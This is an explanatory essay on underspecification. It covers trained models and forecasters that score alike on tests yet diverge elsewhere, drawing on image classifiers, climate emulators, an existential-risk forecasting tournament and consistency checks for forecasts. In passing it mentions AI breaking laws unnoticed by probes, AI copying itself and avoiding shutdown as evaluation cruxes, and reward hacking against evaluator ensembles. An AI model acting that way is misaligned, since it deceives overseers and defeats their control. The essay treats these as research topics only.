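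No judge supplied labels, so the model had no judge's mistakes to copy, although it had originally learned from human-written text. But the concept that makes the labels coherent need not be the one the developers want. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing would lead the model to prefer that poem. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains the success of such methods by treating the pretrained model as a prior, under which the most coherent answers have the shortest description. In terms of Bayes' rule, the prior odds decide between the candidates, without new evidence about the right answer. That works if truth is the concept the model picks up most readily.

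In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods on cases where a model might pick up on another concept more readily than truth. They paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems, picked one of each pair at random, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with it. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation instead changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly all of them gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

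Another approach is to train on easy questions with known answers and apply the result to harder ones. A probe trained only to compare the sizes of numbers ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. The 87% result came from a model with 70 billion parameters, and the figure fell to 67% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining this training with unsupervised methods helped in some tests, but not reliably.

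The experiments did not test methods that fine-tune the model, such as the one Wen and colleagues used, and these may hold up better. But an unsupervised probe only separates statements into two groups, without indicating which group is true, and Canavan and colleagues made the task easier by using the correct answers to decide. Nobody would have those answers when using a probe to detect, say, an AI breaking the law in ways that humans would not notice. People might then not discover that a probe had learned the wrong concept until it failed catastrophically.

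## Trained models with equal test scores that diverge elsewhere

Many of the tied candidates so far were worked out on paper or built on purpose. Researchers can also measure how much models differ after ordinary training, most simply by training the same model several times with different random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and it determines a neural network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. There is no reason to prefer one seed to another, so if two seeds give models with the same test score but different behaviour elsewhere, the difference comes from an arbitrary choice.

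### Fifty copies of one image classifier

After their epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues used this idea to look for underspecification in trained models. They retrained each model, changing only a small detail, usually the random seed, and confirmed that the copies scored almost equally on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Then they ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. Some compare scores across subgroups, some use data from a new source, and some change one feature of an input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

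In 2020 they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the ordinary test the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT. These copies shared the first stage of training and differed only in the last. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the test photographs and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. Standard deviations are in brackets.

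| Test images | ResNet-50, % correct | BiT, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the fifty ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If their scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be roughly ten points apart. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which copies would do better on corrupted images, since the correlation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on one kind of corruption did not reliably predict accuracy on another either.

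Models with the same test score can also get different images wrong. Two models that are each right 75.9% of the time could disagree on between 0% and 48% of the images. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images. For the kinds of object that also appear in ObjectNet, they disagreed on about 25% of the ordinary images and 51% of the ObjectNet images.

The same thing happened with a medical model designed for real use, which detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted risks match the true frequency of disease) on the four familiar cameras, but their calibration differed markedly on the fifth. The seed used in training would therefore affect how reliable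 the predicted risks were at a clinic with that camera. The fifth camera supplied only 287 images, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not fully explain why the copies' accuracy varied more there.

Underspecification also occurs in models that are not neural networks, such as polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that a score needs only one from each cluster, and the training data give little evidence of which one affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice of variants from the clusters, using the records of mostly British volunteers. The scores were about equally accurate on other British volunteers, but their accuracy varied far more among volunteers classed as non-British. A score's accuracy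 rank in one group was only weakly related to its rank in the other, with a Spearman correlation of 0.135 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Choosing variants by a standard rule rather than at random slightly improved accuracy in the British group but not in the other.

### Spread and shared failure

Models can also fail a stress test because of a flaw in the data, which D'Amour and colleagues illustrate with a classifier of skin lesions. Doctors had drawn ink around the lesions they thought were cancerous, and the classifier relied heavily on the ink. Any model that did as well as possible on those photographs would use the ink, whatever its seed, so every copy's score would drop by a similar amount on unmarked skin. A spread in scores between copies indicates instead that the data were compatible with several behaviours. One copy may even behave correctly, but nothing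 in the training procedure selects it.

Real failures usually come partly from the data and partly from which of the many rules that fit the data a model happens to learn. Pixelating images cut ResNet-50's average accuracy by 56 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between copies trained from different seeds, so the choice of seed accounts for little of that failure. But a shared drop doesn't prove that the data are at fault, because the training method may consistently favour the same wrong rule whatever the seed. Retraining therefore finds only some of the models that would pass the same tests, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their protocol conservative. Other methods search more widely by deliberately training diverse models.

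Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used the records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict who would survive for ten years after treatment. They trained a neural network and a model made of decision trees on the same data. Clinicians expect survival to fall, or at least not rise, as the cancer stage advances, if everything else stays the same. Both models broke this rule, and their curves had quite different shapes. When the researchers forced the decision-tree model to follow the rule, its accuracy on the test data did not fall, so the implausible pattern had not made it more accurate.

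### Climate models over a warmer ocean

Climate projection is harder to test, because the records stop at the present and the decisions concern a warmer world. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first round of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, in which six groups submitted eight AI models of the atmosphere, including two versions of one model at different resolutions. The models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, mostly for the years 1979 to 2014. Each then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, given sea surface temperature and sea ice extent. About ten of those years were outside most models' training data.

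The models did as well as GFDL-CM4, a conventional model based on physical equations, by many measures. Most had smaller average errors than CM4 for temperature, wind and humidity, and slightly smaller errors in their response to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The comparison somewhat favours the AI models because errors were measured against ERA5, and CM4 was never fitted to it.

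Henn and colleagues then asked for simulations with every sea surface 2 K or 4 K warmer, a standard experiment in climate science.

| AI models | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land response to warmer seas |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD, DLESyM | Captured well | Warms more than the sea, as in CM4 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Captured well | Warms, but no more than the sea |
| ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Cools |

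The models therefore disagreed about whether the land would warm or cool. Their rainfall predictions varied similarly, although most agreed with CM4 that rain would increase in the tropical belts where winds converge. Nobody has observed a uniformly warmer ocean, so there is no definitive right answer. But Henn and colleagues call the cooling implausible, because physics-based models have long predicted that land warms faster than sea, and observations support this.

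The models' earlier test results were not identical. All three models that cooled the land had also underestimated recent warming, so comparing warming trends, a test that is practical to run, gave some warning. Average errors and the response to El Niño were more alike across models and gave less warning. Even the trend did not separate ArchesWeather from NeuralGCM-HRD, which both captured recent warming but differ in how strongly land responds. Because the groups used different designs, the experiment also can't isolate the effect of chance in training, as changing only the random seed does. Henn and colleagues considered whether the results depended on how each model fills in sea temperatures at points on land, but this did not fully explain them.

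Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, separated the variation between runs of one model, which comes from chaotic weather, from the variation between the averages of different models. For monthly land temperature, the variance between five of the AI models was about the same in the ten held-out years, 2015–2024 (0.69 K²), as in the training years (0.73 K²). With seas 2 K warmer, it was 1.42 K², a standard deviation of about 1.2 K compared with about 0.85 K in the training years.

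The uncertainty range is 0.64–0.82 K² for the training years and 0.78–1.70 K² for the warmer seas, so the two overlap slightly. But Landsberg and colleagues probably understated the disagreement about warming, because they subtracted each model's average over time before comparing the models, which removes lasting differences. They also left out cBottle and MD-1.5, two of the three models that cooled the land.

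They made the same calculation for five physics-based models over the training years and found a variance of 2.18 K², three times that of the AI models. Landsberg and colleagues suggest that the AI models agree more closely because they all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5. If so, their agreement is not a sign of accuracy, and they could all be wrong about a climate that ERA5 does not contain. The AI models' monthly temperatures varied less than ERA5's and the physics-based models' varied more, so neither group's spread is a safe measure of uncertainty.

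### A clock in place of a cause

AIMIP did not let the models use carbon dioxide as an input, because CO2 rises so steadily that a model can infer the year from it and learn when past events happened without learning what caused them. An earlier version of ACE, the Allen Institute for AI's climate emulator, received CO2 and reproduced the historical warming, but ACE2.1-ERA5 did not receive CO2 and did not reproduce the warming.

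The earlier version's success fits at least two candidates, one in which the air warms because the sea beneath it warms and another in which the air warms whenever the CO2 figure rises. Sea temperature and CO2 rose together throughout the record, so historical data barely distinguish the candidates, but holding one quantity fixed does. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) recount in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* that a related version, ACE2-SHiELD, did not warm at the expected rate when given the observed sea temperatures with CO2 fixed at its 1979 level. Physics-based models do warm in such a test, because heat and moisture from the sea reach the air and then the land.

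To discourage reliance on any one input, Yermakov and colleagues randomly hid up to 20 of the model's 44 inputs during training. The resulting model underestimated the warming of 2015–2024 by 0.18 K per decade, about a third less than the 0.28 K for the same model trained on the same historical data without hidden inputs. Its average errors were also smaller for 47 of 51 output variables, but its total atmospheric water drifted further from ERA5 in the test years.

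Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, changed the training data instead. ACE2-SHiELD had simulated cooling over land when the seas warmed by 4 K, and in another version the atmosphere had warmed fully almost at once after CO2 suddenly quadrupled. Clark and colleagues used a physics-based simulator to produce nine five-year runs in which the seas warmed by 1 K a year while CO2 jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and four times a central value. A model trained partly on these runs was accurate in both situations and needed about 25% fewer training samples than either earlier model.

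The improvement came from breaking the link between the two inputs, which no amount of extra historical data would have done. But Clark and colleagues measured accuracy against the simulator that produced the training data. If the simulator misrepresents how land responds to a warmer sea, the new model will too.

### Language models that differ only in seed

D'Amour and colleagues also tested BERT, an early language model. They trained it from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human ratings. But they differed in how they linked occupations to gender. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

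*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of repeated runs, with 50 training runs of a family of text-generating models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares the final predictions of nine of the largest models and finds two clear outliers. Both had sudden jumps in training loss and performed unusually, which was already visible in ordinary measurements, so they are poor examples of models that tie on ordinary tests.

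*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the losses of its 300-million-parameter models had a standard deviation of only about 0.008 when both the initial weights and the order of the data varied. Averaging the predictions of several such models still improved them. Averaging would not have helped if the models had all made the same errors, so models with almost the same loss must have been wrong in different places. Varying either the initial weights or the data order alone produced most of the benefit.

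The differences may shrink in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. During training, the predictions became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never reconverged. Predictions converged sooner and more reliably for common words and function words such as "the" than for rare words and words that carry most of the meaning.

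This is some reason to expect less arbitrary variation from large models on ordinary text, though the models of known size in these repeated runs have at most a few hundred million parameters. An average can also hide a rare disagreement. Suppose one model gives an answer a 99% probability and another gives it 1%, but the situation arises only once in a million predictions. Their disagreement adds less than 0.000005 to the average divergence, too little to notice in a general test, even if the answer matters a great deal.

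### When test scores do carry over

Test scores often predict performance elsewhere, especially when the models' scores are far apart. BiT beat ResNet-50 by ten points on the ordinary ImageNet test and also did better on every stress test, including by 36 points on pixelated images and 26 on ObjectNet. Copies of BiT disagreed with one another on 25% of ObjectNet images, half the rate for copies of ResNet-50. D'Amour and colleagues cite other research in which larger models and more data improved results on many stress tests, and these gains closely tracked gains on ordinary tests.

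Ordinary test scores somewhat predicted ObjectNet accuracy even among the BiT copies. The correlation was 0.47, although with only 30 copies the plausible range was wide, from 0.13 to 0.71. Among the ResNet-50 copies it was 0.22, which could be chance. The ordinary test is therefore useful for choosing between ResNet-50 and BiT, but it helps little in choosing between two copies of ResNet-50, which is the kind of choice that remains after the clearly worse candidates are ruled out.

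The climate models ACE2 and NeuralGCM reproduced some decades-long trends surprisingly well, given that they were trained to predict weather only six hours to a few days ahead. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends*, ran each model 37 times and compared its trends for 1981–2014 with ERA5. Both models captured the rapid warming of the Arctic and did better than physics-based models on warming high in the tropical atmosphere. But they underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the southwestern United States and missed the drying in arid regions.

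These are real trends, which makes the result more convincing than agreement with another simulator. It is still an easier test than raising sea temperatures by 4 K, because the models had trained on many of the same years and received the observed sea temperatures, and ACE2 also received CO2. Sea temperature and CO2 rise together in the record, so a model loses little accuracy by relying on the wrong one. The success therefore supports using such models for conditions like those of recent decades, but it is much weaker evidence about conditions where sea temperature and CO2 don't change together.

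### Disagreement without an answer key

Researchers could measure the accuracy of the image classifiers and genetic scores because people had labelled the photographs and the volunteers' eye pressure was on record. Researchers tend to choose stress tests they can score, so the results sample only cases they can check. We can't tell from these experiments whether models diverge more or less on questions without known answers.

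Researchers can measure disagreement between models without knowing the correct answer, as they did for the warmer seas. If one model predicts that land will cool and another that it will warm, at least one is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, because models that learned from the same records may share a mistake. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, therefore treat success on the historical record as necessary but insufficient. They add that tests on simulations held out from training show whether an AI model matches the simulator, which may itself be wrong about the Earth. Physics-based models still differ considerably in how much warming they predict from a given rise in CO2.

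Later records will settle some of these disagreements because the seas are warming. But they will not show what the climate would have been without the rise in greenhouse gases, which scientists need to know to work out the effect of that rise.

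## Forecasters with equal track records who disagree about catastrophe

Human forecasters, like trained models, can score equally well on the same tests and still disagree on consequential questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score forecasts, brought together two groups who later did about equally well on short-term questions. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 differed sixfold.

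### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to a post by Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, usually up to two years. The experts worked on subjects related to threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The participants made forecasts, explained them and argued about them over four stages. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

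The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported the medians below in July 2023. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Median estimate of the chance by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one threat tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from a general outlook. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, reports that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion.

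The tournament's report also compared the participants most worried about AI with those least worried, and found surprisingly close agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. Because the two groups mostly expected the same things over the next few years, the events of those years would do little to show which group was right.

The medians may not represent experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out but only 19% of the superforecasters did, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange-sounding arguments. These are reasons not to read the table as a comparison of two professions, but they don't make the disagreement between these particular people any easier to settle.

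### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published that September, reported that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between a median forecaster and one slightly above the median. The difference was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters' short-run accuracy also had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each long-run risk. Relying on the forecasters with the best records would therefore not have produced a consistent view of the risks.

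The questions were not demanding. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. But the questions revealed large differences in skill. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly where the 3rd percentile would be.

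Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
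| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. How much this favours the experts' view of the risk depends on whether the outcomes were independent. If they were, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. They probably weren't, because faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together. If the four outcomes count as only one piece of evidence, the odds on the experts' view should rise by a factor of only two to four.

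The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. If specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, their forecasts would look good on AI and bad on climate technology even if they understood the future of neither field better than the superforecasters did.

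It should still carry some weight, because the pace of AI affects estimates of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the institute's newest results on catastrophe, from a May and June 2026 survey of its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% in a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and at 10% in a rapid one, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

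Someone who accepts that fivefold difference, and who underestimated how fast AI would advance, has a reason to raise their estimate. But the benchmark scores are evidence only about how soon powerful AI will arrive, and people who agree about that can still disagree about what it would do.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023 to find out what the two sides really disagreed about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this follow-up, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven "concerned" participants, all experts, worked for eight weeks with eleven "sceptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested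 the concerned participants.

Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition included extinction and collapses such as one in which fewer than a million people remain for at least a million years, so no one could check the answer to part of the question. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Some of this small change had little to do with debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

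Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations rather than theory, while the lack of one would reassure the concerned, because several years would have passed without the dangers they expected. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5% on average, from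 22.7 percentage points to 21.48.

The institute suggests that no single question could do much better, since people who knew of one would already disagree less. That isn't true in general, because officials with different accounts of an epidemic can disagree completely until somebody measures how long patients stay infectious. A better explanation in this case is that the two groups' reasons barely overlapped. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about whether research could make AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Forecasts of near-term economic effects, which feature in many public arguments about AI, were weak cruxes for both groups.

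The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median date was 2450, and the concerned participants' was 2045. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned participants.

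These dates reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Both observations are true, and a benchmark score in 2030 will not show which is the better guide to AI.

The 2026 survey found similar agreement on smaller harms. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. When these questions are settled, the outcomes can hardly show which group is more accurate, because their forecasts are so close.

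### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Forecasters usually improve by finding out when they were wrong, and tournaments reward the ones who are right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this feedback comes too slowly for existential risk, and that good short-term proxies are hard to find. Some researchers therefore score forecasts without waiting for outcomes.

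In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing forecasters with strong records into separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully should do the same, because that is the best way to predict the other team's median.

The scheme can also reward laziness. Suppose three people forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. A guess takes no effort and gives 0, a quick search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If everyone submits 0, they all win, and nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that if one person is known to do the modelling regardless of what the others do, the others will do it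 too, provided that everybody expects careful work to lead to the same number. That condition failed in the tournament on existential risk, where careful experts and careful superforecasters knew that they had reached different numbers.

Private knowledge is another difficulty, because a forecaster who has read something the other team hasn't seen has an incentive to ignore it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A large team helps with information that people find separately, but it helps less with an unusual, correct argument that most people would reject.

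To test the incentive, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities less than a month ahead, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for being close to the true values, another competed for prizes for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group's prizes were awarded by lottery. The best guesses of the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the control group. When scored on the whole range of values they considered likely, the group that predicted the panel did slightly worse than the group that predicted the true values. So on these questions, rewarding people for predicting the panel motivated them about as well as rewarding them for predicting outcomes. However, the panel was accurate on these questions, and nobody can check whether a panel's forecasts of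 extinction are accurate.

The same researchers then used the method on questions whose answers can't be observed. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which people could check later. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the reported total was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

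An error in the total doesn't prove that the ranking was wrong, and nobody can rerun 2020 with a federal mask mandate to check it. Later studies supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning only large gatherings. They found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. However, the order in the question was stricter than most American ones.

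In the existential risk tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Whether that favours the lower estimates depends on whose views are worth predicting. Paying people to match the superforecasters would pull answers on extinction towards 1%, while paying them to match the experts would pull answers towards 6%. The organiser therefore has to decide in advance which group to trust when choosing the panel.

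### Probabilities that have to fit together

Another way to score a forecaster without outcomes is to ask several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability of A, and it must equal the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A happens. Forecasts that satisfy all such rules are coherent. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are coherent exactly when nobody can place a set of bets against them that wins whatever happens.

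*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes an AI model that forecast a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a 40% chance that the return would be between −1 and 0, a 38.33% chance that it would be between 0 and 1, and an 81.67% chance that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 78.33%.

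Suppose the model has to trade at its own odds. An opponent buys one ticket from it for $40 that pays $100 if the return is between −1 and 0, and another for $38.33 that pays $100 if the return is between 0 and 1. The opponent also sells the model a ticket for $81.67 that pays $100 if the return is between −1 and 1, and so starts $3.34 ahead.

| Return | Opponent collects | Opponent pays out | Opponent's final profit |
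|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Between 0 and 1 | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | $3.34 |

The loss is certain before anyone knows the return, so researchers can use it to grade forecasts about 2050 as easily as forecasts about tomorrow. The loss shows that at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, but not which one.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked two of OpenAI's language models such questions. The table shows the share of cases with a violation larger than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For an event and its opposite, a violation that large means the two probabilities added up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

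| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in other words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did better on every check but still failed the hardest one more than half the time. When Fluri and colleagues told it to work out the opposite question before answering, large violations of the first check fell to 2.9%, but those of the second rose to 17.3%. A predictor can be excellent on average and still contradict itself. Leela, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes estimated a player's chances of winning very differently after the researchers rotated or mirrored the board in a way that didn't affect the game.

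Estimates of extinction risk can also depend on the answer format. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in a million, gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. The effect is probably smaller for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities, but the institute had not measured it in the tournament.

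If coherent forecasters also tended to be accurate, the checks could stand in for outcomes that arrive too late. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), using ten checks and two sets of questions with known answers. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. The check on an event and its opposite was much less reliable, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36 respectively.

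Later work found the same association in newer models. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen and found a correlation of 0.91 between their rankings by coherence and by accuracy. The guaranteed profit from betting against the models varied about a hundredfold, although their Brier scores were all between 0.197 and 0.216. Coherence also depended heavily on how the questions were asked. Mentioning that the user's phone battery was at 70% made one model's forecasts less coherent, and asking it all fourteen related questions at once removed nearly all the incoherence. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well on two simple checks.

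These correlations may only mean that a capable model is good at both tasks. A decision-maker needs to know whether making a forecaster more coherent makes it more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks. They note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who would pass them all while being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

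In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy by training a language model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1. This cut the measures of inconsistency by 82–90% and the Brier score by 9.3%. But the training used the real outcomes of earlier questions, and the model could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Another language model without this training removed every inconsistency but made the Brier score 4% worse. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from evidence in the reasoning rather than from consistency.

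Both groups in the tournament pass the most obvious test of coherence, since neither group's median probability of extinction is higher than its median probability of catastrophe, which includes extinction. An opponent could buy a ticket that pays $100 on extinction from the median superforecaster for $1, sell it to the median expert for $6, and on paper keep $5 whatever happened. That profit would come from their disagreement and would be the same whichever of them was closer to the truth. A forecaster can be coherent, agree with skilled peers and still be wrong about extinction.

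## Finding where candidates disagree and choosing the test

The forecasters who argued about AI risk knew that they disagreed, but developers usually train only one model, so they may not know that another would fit the same data and behave differently. They first need to find candidates that differ on consequential questions, and then a test that separates those candidates at an acceptable cost.

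### Why ordinary ensembles share mistakes

The easiest way to get several candidates is to train several models or take them from different companies. Comparing the answers of such a group, called an ensemble, reveals some disagreements, but the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Accurate models shared more of their errors than inaccurate ones, even when they came from different companies.

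Models can share more errors than random guessing would produce because some wrong answers attract almost everybody. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* and still found more shared errors than chance would produce among 38 models. They also measured how similar two models were by how much a compression program could shorten one model's text using patterns in the other's. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. A developer could use this similarity measure to pick models that are less likely to fail together, without knowing any correct answers.

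Voting doesn't remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes didn't show which one.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how little the extra members can add. Suppose J models score the same answers, their errors are equally large, and the average correlation between the errors is ρ. Averaging the scores then reduces error only as much as averaging this many independent models would:

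effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

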